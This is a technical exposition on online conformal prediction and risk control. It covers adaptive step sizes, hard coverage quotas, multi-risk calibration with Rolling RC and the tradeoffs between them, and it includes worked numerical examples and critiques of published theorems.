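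With r = 0.1 and a constant stake of 2, a miss multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a hit by 0.8. Starting from a wealth of 1, three misses in a row trigger an alarm. But in the worked example, the 20 hits before the shift reduce the wealth to about 0.012, and the seven misses raise it only to 15.6. An eighth miss would trigger the alarm, and it would have come in round 28 if θ had stayed fixed at 1. The stake affects how quickly the test detects a violation, but the limit on false alarms holds for any stake that keeps the wealth from going negative.

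Timans and colleagues point out that Rolling RC accumulates nearly the same evidence as their test, because θ is a running sum of the differences lₜ − r. Rolling RC uses the sum to resize the next prediction set, while their test uses a product to decide when to stop.

A separate test for each candidate threshold checks whether it is still safe, and any threshold that triggers an alarm is discarded. If none remain, the model itself needs attention. The limit on false alarms applies to each threshold separately and doesn't cover a user who picks a new threshold from the remaining ones in every round. Each test also still needs the true answer each time.

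## What does the guarantee cost when the data do not shift?

The feedback rule corrects every deviation from the target, including those due to chance. Suppose a perfect method uses the true distribution of the data, and each of its prediction sets misses with probability exactly α, independently of the past. Its number of misses after T rounds still varies around αT, with a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)T). For α = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the standard deviation is 30, so 1,030 misses instead of 1,000 would not be unusual.

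The miss count of ACI with a constant step size can't vary that much. If ACI updates the score threshold directly, with scores between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.05, the telescoping argument shows that its miss count always stays within (1 + 0.05)/0.05 = 21 of αT. The perfect method's count would have about a 48% chance of being outside this range after 10,000 rounds and a 94% chance after a million. To stay inside the range, ACI has to keep moving its threshold, even if it started at the right value.

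If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.9 gives 90% coverage. A miss raises the threshold to 0.945, a second miss in a row raises it to 0.99, and a third raises it above 1, where the set contains every possible answer. In the long run, the threshold has a standard deviation of about √(γα(1 − α)/2), or 0.047, so the chance of coverage in a given round is typically between 85% and 95%. With split conformal prediction and 10,000 past scores, coverage would typically be within 0.3 percentage points of 90%.

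Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that with a constant step and a fixed model, the chance of coverage returns to 0% and to 100% infinitely often, even on independent data. In practice, mainly the returns to 100% matter, because in the example above the threshold would need about 180 hits in a row to fall from 0.9 to 0, which has probability around 10⁻⁸⁵.

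### Smaller and smaller steps

The obvious remedy is to shrink the step size over time. With γₜ = t^(−0.6), for example, the step is 1 in the first round and 0.004 after 10,000 rounds. Since the plain telescoping proof requires a fixed step, Angelopoulos and colleagues divide each update by its own step. The intermediate values of the threshold no longer cancel completely, but the weights 1/γₜ only ever rise, so what remains is at most the threshold's range times the last weight. For scores between 0 and B, the gap between the miscoverage rate and α is at most

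(B + γ₁)/(γ_T × T).

For the steps above and B = 1, this is 5 percentage points after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.21 for a constant step of 0.05.

In return, when the data are independent, their distribution is stable and the model is fixed, the threshold converges to the correct value under two conditions on the step sizes. Their sum must be infinite, so that the threshold can reach the correct value from any starting point, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that random fluctuations die out. Step sizes of t^(−a) meet both conditions if a is above 1/2 and at most 1. If the base learner retrains after every round, the distribution of its scores must also stabilize.

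Small steps are a handicap when a shift does come. Suppose the required threshold jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 after 10,000 rounds, and every smaller threshold misses. A constant step of 0.05 needs nine misses to catch up, while the decayed step needs about 112. The user can reset the step to a larger value after a suspected shift. With N resets, the gap is at most (2N + 1)(B + largest step)/(smallest step × T), so occasional resets don't spoil the long-run guarantee as long as the steps don't become too small. (The paper has 2N where it should have 2N + 1, which would make the bound zero for a run without resets.)

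Angelopoulos and colleagues compared fixed and decaying steps on electricity demand in New South Wales, which shifts a lot, and on 45,000 shuffled ImageNet photographs, which don't shift. They used held-out data to estimate the chance of coverage in each round. That chance was much steadier with decaying steps on both streams, while long-run coverage was nearly the same for both kinds of step.

Choosing a method by its coverage over moving windows of 1,000 rounds would have favored the constant step, even though it was less stable. Its windowed coverage stayed closer to 90% than that of decaying steps or even the best fixed threshold. This is a symptom of overcorrection, because after an unlucky run of misses the constant-step method outputs very wide intervals that are almost certain to contain the true value.

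### How strict can the constraint be?

Decaying steps make the threshold steadier but control the miss count less tightly. Gui and colleagues derive the best possible tradeoff between the two. They require the miscoverage rate to stay within κT^(−β) of α at every T and on every data sequence, where κ is a constant of at least 1/2 and β, between 0 and 1, sets how strict the constraint is. The number of misses can therefore differ from αT by at most κT^(1−β). Constant-step ACI satisfies the constraint with β = 1, and steps of t^(−0.6) satisfy it with β = 0.4.

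To measure how much the constraint worsens performance on independent data, Gui and colleagues compare a method with an oracle that knows the distribution and covers the true answer with probability exactly 1 − α in every round. The disagreement is the number of rounds in which only one of the two sets contains the true answer. If the scores are evenly spread, a threshold of either 0.93 or 0.87 disagrees with the oracle's threshold of 0.90 in 3% of rounds. Errors in opposite directions add to the disagreement instead of cancelling as they do in the long-run average.

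Some disagreement with the oracle is unavoidable even without a constraint, because the method has to learn the threshold from data. The error in the threshold after t rounds is of order 1/√t, and these errors add up to order √T over T rounds. With evenly spread scores, split conformal prediction disagrees with the oracle in about 50 of the first 10,000 rounds, while constant-step ACI with γ = 0.05 disagrees in nearly 400.

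Gui and colleagues prove that, under the constraint, the smallest disagreement any method can guarantee is of order T^max(1/2, β). For ACI with steps proportional to t^(−(1−β)), the disagreement is of order T^((1+β)/2) if β is strictly between 0 and 1 and the scores have a density bounded away from zero and infinity. The table gives values for T = 10,000. Its last two columns omit constant factors, so only their pattern is meaningful.

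| β | Permitted deviation in misses (κ = 2) | Minimum disagreement | Disagreement of ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,262 | 100 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 32 | 631 | 2,512 |

At β = 1 the two rates are the same, and every method that satisfies the constraint differs from the oracle in a fixed fraction of all rounds.

The minimum starts to rise at β = 1/2 because the oracle's miss count typically differs from its expected value by about √T. If β is below 1/2, the permitted range grows faster than √T, so the oracle would need only a bounded number of corrections on average, however long the run.

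If β is above 1/2, the range the constraint permits grows more slowly than the fluctuations in the oracle's count. Gui and colleagues divide the run into blocks of about T^(2−2β) rounds, just long enough for the oracle's count to fluctuate beyond that range. In each block, the constrained method must then differ from the oracle in about T^(1−β) rounds. There are about T^(2β−1) blocks, so the total is about T^β disagreements. For T = 10,000 and β = 0.75, ignoring constants again, that is 100 blocks of 100 rounds with 10 disagreements each, or 1,000 disagreements in total. Better learning can't reduce this number, because the argument also applies to a method that knows the distribution.

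### A method that intervenes only at the limit

ACI does not attain the minimum because it adjusts its threshold after every outcome. The threshold therefore fluctuates by about √γₜ, and over the whole run these fluctuations add up to the higher rate. The method that attains the minimum uses ordinary split conformal prediction unless the next outcome could break a limit on misses. It outputs every possible answer if another miss would break the upper limit, and the empty set if another hit would break the lower limit.

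With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, for example, the number of misses after 10,000 rounds must be between 950 and 1,050. If it is 1,050, the method outputs the full set in the next nine rounds and then returns to its ordinary sets. The underlying split conformal method continues to learn from every round, including overridden ones.

Gui and colleagues simulated a regression problem with evenly spread scores, using 500 runs of 250,000 rounds. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the overrides added almost nothing to the disagreement, and for β of 1/2 or more the disagreement grew roughly like T^β, as predicted. Under the same constraint (κ = 2), ACI accumulated disagreement faster than their method for β = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, even though ACI started at the correct threshold and split conformal prediction had to learn it. The simulation confirms the theory when its assumptions hold exactly, but it doesn't show how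 the method performs on real data.

The optimality also applies only while the data don't shift. Suppose this method has seen 10,000 daytime images with its miss count on target, and the errors double at night. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, its sets miss 55% of the time until the method reaches the limit after about 110 night images. From then on, it needs full sets in about four rounds out of five to stay within the limit. This fraction falls only slowly because daytime scores dominate the method's list for thousands of rounds. ACI with a constant step of 0.05, on errors scaled between 0 and 1, would approach the new threshold within a few dozen rounds. Gui and colleagues list informative sets under drift as an open question.

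Many users would worry about too many misses but not about too few. In an appendix, Gui and colleagues allow different limits for the two cases, and the looser limit determines the rate. If a user limits only the excess misses, even to a constant number, the minimum disagreement stays at order √T.

### A quota that misses may never exceed

Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studies a one-sided rule with no tolerance. After every round t, the number of misses must be at most αt, rounded down. Such a rule suits a workshop that can make one emergency repair for every ten parts already inspected. With α = 0.1, the quota of misses is zero for the first nine rounds and rises to one in round 10. Only the full set is certain not to miss, so the first nine sets must be full on every stream.

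Liu measures the price in set size, as the total excess over the most efficient sets with a miss probability of α. He assumes independent data and a full set of finite size. He also assumes that as the miss probability moves away from α, the cost in size rises roughly with the square of the distance. Under these conditions, the minimum price depends on when the user measures it:

| Measure of excess size | Minimum price |
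|---|---|
| Expected excess at a final round T known in advance | order log T |
| Largest expected excess at any round up to T | order T^(1/3) |
| Largest excess reached in each run, averaged over runs | order √T |

Much of the extra set size comes from misses that the quota allowed but the method did not use. If T is known in advance, a method can be designed to use the whole quota by round T. Suppose T is 20 and α is 0.1, so the quota is zero through round 9, one in rounds 10 to 19, and two in round 20. To finish with exactly two misses, the first must occur in rounds 10 to 19 and the second in round 20. Liu's Counting method gives all such sequences equal probability. It targets a miss probability of 1/10 in round 10, then 1/9 in round 11 if there has been no miss, and so on. In round 20 it forces a miss by outputting the empty set, which lowers the total size but is useless to the person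 who needs that prediction.

If the user may check the total in any round, the method can't postpone its savings until the end. It also needs a reserve of unused misses, because without one, every unlucky miss would force a series of full sets. A reserve of L misses adds about L to the size, and the adjustments that keep it near that level add about T/L². The sum is smallest when L is about T^(1/3). Liu's Barrier method keeps its reserve below 4 + t^(1/3), with the second term rounded up, a limit of 26 after 10,000 rounds.

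The √T excess comes from chance variation within a single run. If a run contains more difficult cases than usual, the method has to output larger sets to stay within its quota. An easy run allows sets that are smaller by about as much, so the two cancel when averaged over runs at a fixed time, but not if the user picks the worst moment of each run in hindsight.

All of these excesses become negligible per round as T grows. In a simulated model where the full set has size 1 and the ideal sets average 0.88, Barrier's largest expected excess over 16,380 rounds was 18.9, or about 0.1% of the total size. The best possible value was about 5.7, so a method with the optimal rate can still have more than three times the minimum excess. Learning the thresholds from data instead of knowing them added only 0.14 to the final expected excess.

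The rates look low next to the disagreement of order T for β = 1, partly because Liu's quota has no lower limit and partly because set size adds up differently from disagreement. A method that alternates between miss probabilities of 5% and 15% disagrees with the oracle in 5% of rounds, but its larger and smaller sets nearly cancel in total size, leaving only the squared deviations. In Liu's simulated model, the excess size per round is a quarter of the squared deviation. For ACI with γ = 0.05 acting on the requested miss probability, the excess totals only about 9 over 16,380 rounds. ACI would exceed the quota by at most three misses, so a user who can tolerate that may not need Barrier on a run of this length.

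Liu also tested the quota on California house prices with two regression models. Ordinary ACI exceeded the quota in every run, by up to 12 misses. Adding a guard, which outputs the full set whenever a miss would break the quota, made the intervals 2.9% longer on average for one model and 4.1% longer for the other. Barrier's intervals were 1% to 2% shorter than guarded ACI's. Real data may not meet the efficiency assumptions behind the rates, and Liu could not verify them here.

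### When interval length is part of the guarantee

The constraint of Gui and colleagues does not limit set size. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, seeks short intervals as well as coverage, and compares their length with that of the shortest fixed interval that would have reached the coverage target in hindsight. On exchangeable data, a method can match this length with high probability while its expected coverage falls below the target by only about √(log T/T).

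On arbitrary sequences, a method that keeps its average interval length within a factor μ of the benchmark must sometimes make many more than αT misses. The required length might be anything from a tiny minimum width w up to 1, and the method can miss at one scale after another. If it limits its longest interval to μ times the benchmark, the number of misses grows by a factor of order log(1/w)/log μ. Srinivas gives a method that attains this rate for μ above 3.

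No method can be optimal on both arbitrary sequences and independent data. If α is below 1/4 and a method guarantees a length within a factor μ on every sequence, it must make extra misses even on some stream of independent data, by a factor of order log(1/w)/log μ or log(1/α), whichever is smaller. This penalty doesn't shrink as T grows, unlike the penalty from a loose coverage constraint.

### Losses other than misses

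The minimum costs found by Gui and colleagues and by Liu apply to the miss indicator with a single target. Rolling RC's constant-step guarantee covers general bounded losses but does not establish a minimum cost. In 2024, Angelopoulos and colleagues listed extending decaying steps to such losses as future work.

Part of that extension is easy. The proof for decaying steps needs only a bounded θ, which Rolling RC's safeguards provide. Under the conditions of the Rolling RC theorem, with steps that never increase, the gap between the average loss and r is therefore at most

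(M − m + 4γ₁B)/(γ_T × T),

where B is now the bound on the loss. Convergence on independent data is harder, because the expected loss would have to cross r at a single value of θ, and a non-monotone loss may cross it several times.

A similar change at β = 1/2 seems plausible for other losses, since their totals also fluctuate by about √T, though the fluctuations may be smaller. For example, if the share of missed pixels has a standard deviation of 0.1 from image to image, its total over 10,000 images varies by 10, compared with 30 for the miss indicator. The existing proof doesn't carry over directly because it relies on the oracle's misses being independent, each with probability α.

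*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a method for general losses on data that don't shift. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method keeps the expected loss at or below the target for every calibration size at once. By contrast, standard split conformal prediction with 500 calibration points and a 10% target has a 48% chance of drawing calibration data that lead to a true miscoverage rate above 10%. The new method requires a monotone loss. It also requires either independent draws from one distribution or a shift whose probability ratios the user knows.

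The method aims below the target by a safety margin that shrinks like √(log log n / n) for n calibration points. Hultberg and colleagues prove that a margin that shrinks faster would not be enough. For a loss between 0 and 1, a target of 10% and δ = 10%, their formula gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points at n = 10,000. With fewer than 53 points, the margin exceeds the target, so the method can output only uninformative sets. The guarantee covers the expected loss of each set on new data, so the average actual loss can still exceed the target by chance.

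## How are several risks controlled at once?

A correct average over whole images can hide failures in a small part of them. In the camera experiment, Rolling RC held average pixel coverage at 80%, but Feldman and colleagues found that coverage in the centre (the middle 50 by 50 pixels) fell below 60% in about 19% of the images, or 17% in the preprint. The processed images measure 448 by 448 pixels, so the centre makes up only about 1.2% of each image. Even if every interval in the centre missed, the other intervals could miss 19% of the time and the overall miscoverage would still be 20%.

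A target for the average coverage of the centre would not solve the problem, because the average can be 80% even if the intervals cover only 7% of the centre in 17 images out of 100 and 95% in the other 83. Feldman and colleagues therefore add a second loss, the centre failure loss, which is 1 if at most 60% of the centre pixels lie inside their intervals and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% for this loss, more than 60% of the centre should be covered in nine images out of ten.

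### One calibration parameter per risk

Each of the k risks gets its own calibration parameter θⁱ, step size γⁱ and target rⁱ, where the raised i is a label and not a power. In every round, the method issues a single prediction set, computes all k losses on that set, and updates each parameter separately:

θⁱₜ₊₁ = θⁱₜ + γⁱ(lⁱₜ − rⁱ).

The parameters form a vector with k entries, and the set-building function f turns this vector into one set. For the camera, f uses a single number λ to scale the intervals of all pixels. Feldman and colleagues consider setting λ to the largest, the mean or the smallest of the stretched entries.

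Suppose the image entry is 1.2, the centre entry is 1.5, and both step sizes are 0.1. The next image has 15% of its pixels outside their intervals, which is better than its target, but its centre fails. The image entry falls to 1.195 and the centre entry rises to 1.59. With exponential stretching, the interval for the pixel in the earlier example (2.5λ metres long) changes as follows, if we assume the same losses under all three rules:

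| Rule for λ | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry | 8.70 m | 9.76 m |
| Mean | 7.25 m | 7.76 m |
| Smallest entry | 5.80 m | 5.76 m |

Using the smallest entry narrows the intervals right after the centre has failed, because the smallest entry follows the risk that is easiest to satisfy. Feldman and colleagues therefore did not test it, and used the largest entry in their main experiment with two risks.

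### Every risk at or below its target

Their Theorem 2 guarantees an upper limit on every risk under these conditions:

1. Each risk has a bound Mⁱ, and f outputs the full set whenever any single entry exceeds its bound, whatever the other entries are.
2. All losses lie between −B and B.
3. Whatever the true answer is, the full set has a loss below rⁱ for every risk.

The step sizes are fixed, as before. After T rounds, the average of each loss is then at most rⁱ + Dⁱ/T, with

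Dⁱ = (Mⁱ + 2γⁱB − θⁱ₁)/γⁱ.

The proof reuses the upper half of the single-risk argument. An entry above its bound triggers the full set, which lowers the entry again, so it never exceeds Mⁱ + 2γⁱB if it starts below that value. The telescoping sum then gives, for each risk,

average loss − rⁱ = (θⁱ_end − θⁱ₁)/(γⁱT),

and putting the upper limit in place of θⁱ_end gives the bound.

The constant D does not grow with the number of risks. In the half-width example with M = 10, γ = 0.5 and a start at 2, D is 18 for a miss indicator, whether the user controls one risk or 20. But D depends on the risk's own step size. In the preprint's camera experiment, the candidates for the two step sizes went down to 0.00001. At that step size, even an entry that starts one unit below its bound has a D of about 100,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing over 2,000 images. The published version raises the smallest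 candidate to 0.005, for which D is about 200 and the permitted excess over 2,000 images is about 10 percentage points.

The lower bound in the single-risk argument fails because a very low entry no longer guarantees an empty set when another entry may require a large set. The loss for the low entry can then stay below its target forever, and the entry can fall without limit. The equation above still holds, but its right side can remain negative instead of shrinking to zero, so the theorem gives an upper bound and not equality.

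When several risks are controlled at once, their averages can't always all converge to their targets. Suppose a user controls the miss indicator twice, with targets of 0.1 and 0.2. Both averages are the same number, so they can't converge to different targets. Every condition of Theorem 2 still holds, and a miscoverage rate of 10% satisfies both upper limits.

In the worked example with the largest-entry rule and both entries starting at 2, the entry for the stricter target is always at least as large as the other. The intervals are the same as when the user controlled only the stricter risk, so there are again 104 misses in the first 1,000 rounds. By then the entry for the looser target has fallen to 2 + 0.5 × (104 − 200) = −46. The risk with the looser target is 9.6 percentage points below that target, which matches the equation's result of (−46 − 2)/(0.5 × 1,000) = −0.096.

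A risk is binding if it is at its target and determines the set size, and slack if it is below its target. Here the risk with a target of 0.1 is binding and the one with a target of 0.2 is slack. In most applications, a user can't tell in advance which risk will be binding, and this may change when the data shift.

### Calibrating each risk on its own

Batch calibration has a similar rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues find the threshold that each risk would need on its own and use the most conservative one. If the false negative rate needs θ = 0.62 and another loss needs θ = 0.71, the method uses 0.71. Because the losses never rise as the set grows, the first risk is no higher at 0.71 than at 0.62. Bai and Ramdas (2026) point out in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* that this works even for infinitely many risks, as long as they share one parameter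 of this kind.

Rolling RC computes every loss on the shared set, while the batch method computes each loss on the set that its own threshold would produce. The batch approach could also run online, although Feldman and colleagues do not discuss this. The method would build a candidate set for each entry, update the entry with that set's loss, and give the user the largest candidate. Each entry would then follow the ordinary single-risk rule, so it would stay bounded in both directions. If the candidates are nested and no loss rises as the set grows, each risk is no higher on the issued sets than on its own candidates, so it ends at or below its target.

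This version has two disadvantages. It needs monotone losses, which Theorem 2 does not. It can also leave every risk below its target. For example, with targets of 0.1 and 0.2 for the miss indicator, the issued interval misses only when both candidate intervals miss, which may happen in fewer than 10% of rounds.

### Largest entry or mean?

The largest-entry rule meets the first condition of Theorem 2 because, if f outputs the full set whenever the largest entry exceeds M, it does so whenever any entry exceeds M.

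The mean does not meet this condition. Suppose M = 10 and the entries are 11 and −31. Their mean is −10, and an interval with a half-width of −10 is empty. The method therefore outputs the empty set when it should output the full set, because the entry 11 is above its bound.

We can work out what the mean does control if there are two risks with the same step size and no stretching. Each update then changes the mean of the entries by

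γ × (mean of the two losses − mean of the two targets).

This is the ordinary update for a single risk, so the average of the two risks converges to the average of their targets, but neither risk is guaranteed to meet its own target. In the example with targets of 0.1 and 0.2, the miscoverage rate settles at 0.15, above the stricter target of 0.1.

An override that outputs the full set whenever any entry exceeds its bound restores the guarantee. Theorem 2 then applies, but the resulting sets may be useless. In the worked example with M = 10 and γ = 0.5, the miscoverage rate first stays near 15% while the two entries drift apart by 0.05 per round. After roughly 230 rounds, the entry for the stricter target passes 10 and the override starts. The other entry keeps falling and lowers the mean. From about round 400 on, the mean is negative whenever the override is off, so the method repeatedly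 outputs nine full sets followed by an empty one. This is the trivial scheme that reaches 10% miscoverage without using the data. With M = 9,999 and γ = 0.05, the override would start only after about four million rounds, and the stricter target would remain violated until then.

In the preprint, Feldman and colleagues compared the two rules on the camera images and found that they performed similarly, with the mean giving slightly narrower intervals. This does not contradict the calculation above, because the test covered only 2,000 images, and the researchers had picked step sizes that worked for both risks on the images just before those 2,000. The published version still proposes both rules but drops the comparison. Using the largest entry is safer for a user who needs each target to hold separately.

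### The claim of equality for every risk

Under Theorem 3, every risk converges exactly to its target if two conditions hold in addition to those of Theorem 2. First, each risk has a lower bound mⁱ, and f outputs the empty set whenever any entry is below its bound. Second, the empty set has a loss above every target.

With two or more risks, no function f can meet these conditions. If one entry is above its upper bound and another is below its lower bound, f would have to output the full set and the empty set at once. The theorem as written is therefore only vacuously true. The miss indicator with two targets shows that the problem is substantive. Its losses meet all the theorem's requirements for losses, so if a suitable f existed, one average would have to equal both 0.1 and 0.2.

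Feldman and colleagues describe the assumption differently in words, saying that the result requires that no entry is too low while another is too high during calibration. The proof works under this assumption because a low entry then always leads to an empty set and rises again, so every entry is bounded in both directions. However, the assumption concerns the whole run, including the data, so a user can't check it in advance. It must eventually fail in the example with two targets and equal step sizes. The difference between the two entries grows by 0.1γ per round regardless of f, so they can't both stay within fixed bounds.

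Anyone implementing the conditions would have to decide which safeguard takes priority. In this example, if the full set takes priority, the miscoverage rate converges to 10%, but the entry for the looser target ends up permanently below its lower bound. The method then outputs an empty set whenever it doesn't output a full one, which is the trivial scheme again. If the empty set takes priority, the rate converges to 20% and the method misses the stricter target. The largest-entry rule avoids both outcomes because it outputs an empty set only when all the entries are low, and so does not meet the added condition on f.

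Feldman and colleagues are more cautious in the published version's discussion, where they write that exact control of several risks "is not necessarily possible" and give an example with targets of 0% miscoverage and an average length of 0. Theorem 2 does not cover that example either, because the full set is not safe for length and the theorem does not allow a miscoverage target of 0. The formal conditions of Theorem 3, now numbered 3.3, have not changed.

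They also say that exact control is possible when changing one risk does not affect the others, but for risks that share one set size, what matters is whether they need the same size. For example, two copies of the miss indicator with the same target are completely dependent, yet both reach that target exactly. Suppose the data don't shift and every expected loss falls steadily as λ grows. Each risk then reaches its target at one particular λ, and the largest of these values determines the sets. All the risks can be exactly on target only if these values are equal. For the camera, the same λ would have to leave out 20% of all pixels and make the centre fail in 10% of images, and there is no reason to expect this.

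### What equality is still possible?

Two weaker statements can replace Theorem 3. Neither is in the paper, but both follow from the steps of its proofs.

The largest-entry rule keeps at least one risk close to its target if f outputs the empty set whenever the largest entry is below m, and the empty set has a loss above every target. All the entries then rise whenever the largest is below m, so the largest can never fall far below m. After T rounds, the risk with the largest entry is therefore at most a constant divided by T below its target. Theorem 2 gives the matching upper limit. The sets are thus never so large that every risk stays well below its target in the long run, although the risk that is close to its target may change over time.

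Every risk can be exactly on target if f makes each loss fall below its target whenever its own entry is above Mⁱ, and rise above its target whenever that entry is below mⁱ, regardless of the other entries. The single-risk proof then applies to each entry separately.

The camera task allows such an f. The centre entry can scale the intervals of the 2,500 centre pixels, and the image entry can scale all the others. If the image entry is above its upper bound, every interval outside the centre is the whole line, so at most 1.2% of the pixels can be missed, which is below the 20% target. If it is below its lower bound, at least 98.8% are missed. The centre failure loss depends only on the centre entry. Image miscoverage therefore converges to 20% and the centre failure rate to 10% on every sequence of images. The interval widths would jump at the edge of the centre square, and an experiment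 is needed to find out whether the intervals would be narrower on average than with a shared λ.

In batch calibration, *MultiRisk* (2025) also uses a separate threshold for each constraint, even when adjusting one threshold to lower its own loss raises another loss. Separate parameters can't help with two targets on the same loss, because there is still only one average to control.

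## What does controlling further risks cost?

In the camera experiment, the second risk made the prediction sets larger. Feldman and colleagues controlled image miscoverage at 20% and centre failure at 10% with the largest-entry rule, and measured both over 2,000 test images in 10 trials. The preprint reports these averages:

| Controlled risks | Pixels covered | Images with a failed centre |
|---|---|---|
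| Image miscoverage | 80% | 17% |
| Image miscoverage and centre failure | 85.6% | 9.9% |

Centre failure is the binding risk, since it ends up almost exactly at its target. Image miscoverage is 14.4%, below its target of 20%. The centre makes up only 1.2% of the pixels, but a single number λ scales every interval, so controlling centre failure also widens the intervals for the other 98.8%.

The paper shows the interval lengths for this experiment only in a plot, but we can roughly estimate the increase. To cover 85.6% instead of 80%, intervals have to be 14% longer if the errors follow a normal distribution and 20% longer if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. The mean length in the single-risk run was 18.04 metres, so this would add 2.5 to 3.7 metres. Giving the centre pixels their own scale, as described earlier, might avoid most of this increase.

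### Tuning the step sizes

Each risk also adds a step size. Feldman and colleagues tried ten values for one risk and every pair from a list of eight values for two risks, which took 64 runs. They kept the pair with the narrowest intervals among those with more than 79.9% coverage and less than 11% centre failure on images 7,001 to 8,000. The same search would take 512 runs for three risks and 4,096 for four.

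The computation is less of a problem than it looks from these numbers, because the base learner's outputs don't depend on θ. It trains only on the images and the true distances, so a user can store its outputs once and rerun only the calibration when θ changes.

A bigger problem is that some pairs pass the test by luck. Suppose a pair with very small step sizes, whose θ hardly moves, has a true centre failure rate of 12%. If the images were independent, the measured rate over 1,000 of them would be below 11% about one time in six. More pairs pass this way as the user tries more of them, and the preference for narrow intervals favours these pairs. Consecutive video images resemble each other, which makes the measured rates even less reliable.

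The theorem allows a single step size for both risks, which would shrink the search to eight runs. But a step size that suits one risk may be too large or too small for the other, because the two losses change their entries by different amounts. A failed centre raises its entry by 0.9γ, while an image with 15% of its pixels missed lowers the image entry by only 0.05γ.

### How a slack risk can fail later

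A slack risk has a less visible drawback, because its entry keeps falling as long as the risk stays below its target. The following example is not in the paper but uses only the paper's update rule.

Suppose a car with the camera drives through a city for 10,000 images. The centre is difficult there, so the intervals are wide and image miscoverage is 10%, below the target of 20%. Each image lowers the image entry by 0.1γ, so it falls by 1,000γ in total. The car then reaches a forest road, where the centre is easy and everything around it is difficult. The centre entry falls, the intervals shrink, and 60% of all pixels are outside their intervals.

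The image entry rises by 0.4γ per image. If it has to return to its starting value before it overtakes the centre entry, this takes 2,500 images. Only then do the intervals start to widen. The overall average at that point is

(10,000 × 0.1 + 2,500 × 0.6)/12,500 = 0.2.

The average has never exceeded its target, so the guarantee holds throughout. A larger step size γ would not help, because it speeds up the fall and the recovery equally.

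The real experiment shows the beginning of such a drift. Image miscoverage was 5.6 percentage points below its target over the 2,000 test images, so the image entry fell by about 112 times its step size. If a shift had then raised image miscoverage to 60%, the entry would have needed 280 images to return to its starting value.

With a single risk, the empty set below m would stop the fall. Here the centre entry keeps the sets large, so nothing does.

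### A floor for each entry

A simple repair is to stop each entry at a floor m:

θₜ₊₁ = max(m, θₜ + γ(lₜ − r)).

This repair is not in the paper either, but a small change to the telescoping argument shows that it works. The floor can only raise an entry, so every update satisfies

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ ≥ γ(lₜ − r).

Now take any window of consecutive rounds and add up these inequalities. The left side telescopes to the entry's value after the window minus its value before it. The entry always stays between m and M′, where M′ is the upper limit from the earlier proof, because the floor doesn't affect the argument for that limit. The difference is therefore at most M′ − m, and dividing by γ gives

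total loss in the window − r × (number of rounds) ≤ (M′ − m)/γ.

If the window starts in round 1, the same sum gives the original upper bound on the overall average, so the floor preserves that guarantee and adds one for every window.

For example, let M = 10, m = 0 and γ = 0.5, with losses and targets between 0 and 1. Then M′ is at most 10.5, and the total loss in any window exceeds its target by at most 21. On the forest road, image miscoverage could stay at 60% for at most 52 images instead of 2,500. Miscoverage could average at most 22.1% over any 1,000 images.

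The floor has to be close to the values θ has to take. With safeguards at ±9,999, the limit would again be too loose to be useful. A floor that is too high keeps the sets larger than necessary. For an interval with half-width θ, zero is a natural choice.

The floor also makes the prediction sets larger. Without it, low losses in the city can offset high losses on the forest road, so the method can output narrow intervals on the forest road for a long time. The floor forces the method to widen them much sooner. A user who cares only about the overall average may prefer to leave it out.

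### Why drift is worse under the mean rule

A falling entry shrinks the sets right away under the mean rule, whereas under the largest-entry rule it has no effect on them until its risk becomes a problem. If image miscoverage is 10 percentage points below its target, the image entry falls by 0.1γ per image. With equal step sizes and no stretching, the mean can stay level only if the centre entry rises by 0.1γ per image, which requires the centre to fail in 20% of images instead of 10%. The drift therefore causes a violation while it is still happening, not just after a later shift.

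A floor on each entry helps here too. Suppose there are two risks, f outputs the full set whenever the mean exceeds M, and no entry can fall below m. If one entry exceeds 2M − m, the mean exceeds M whatever the other entry is, so the mean rule meets the main condition of Theorem 2, with 2M − m as the bound for each entry, and needs no separate override. In the earlier example with miscoverage targets of 0.1 and 0.2, the entry for the looser target would stay near zero, the entry for the stricter target would rise to about twice the required half-width, and miscoverage would settle at 10%.

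Under the mean rule, the bound for each entry with k risks is kM − (k − 1)m. For M = 10 and m = 0, the bound is 20 for two risks and 100 for ten, so the guarantee weakens as risks are added. Under the largest-entry rule, the bound is 10 for any number of risks.

### Does the number of risks matter?

The largest-entry rule needs no correction for the number of risks because its guarantee has no probability of failure. Each upper limit holds on every sequence, so 20 limits also hold together.

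Guarantees with a probability of failure don't combine this easily. If each of 20 guarantees has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 64% if the failures are independent, and 100% if no two ever fail together. The usual remedy is to split the permitted probability of failure among the guarantees, which makes each one harder to achieve.

The number of risks matters to a user who wants no failure of any kind in a given round. If 20 risks each fail in 5% of rounds, and no two fail in the same round, then every round has a failure even though each risk meets its 5% target.

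To prevent this, the user can control a single loss that equals the largest of the individual losses in each round. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this in batch calibration for losses under different perturbations of an input. They treat it as a separate goal from keeping each expected loss below its own target. The same loss works in Rolling RC if it meets the theorem's conditions, but the sets may have to be much larger.

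### Sharing an error probability between settings

Learn then Test, a 2021 method by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and others, is a batch method that has to share an error probability across its tests. Bai and Ramdas note that its guarantees hold with high probability and concern the expected loss under the data's distribution. The user fixes a list of candidate settings, and for each one the method uses calibration data to test the hypothesis that its expected loss is above the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that the method certifies has an expected loss at or below the target.

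Learn then Test corrects for the number of settings, not for the number of risks. Suppose a setting has to pass a separate test for each risk. An unsafe setting violates at least one target, so the method can certify it only if the test for that target makes an error. Further risks only add tests that the setting has to pass, so they don't raise its chance of certification. The correction depends on the number of settings because each additional setting is another opportunity for an error.

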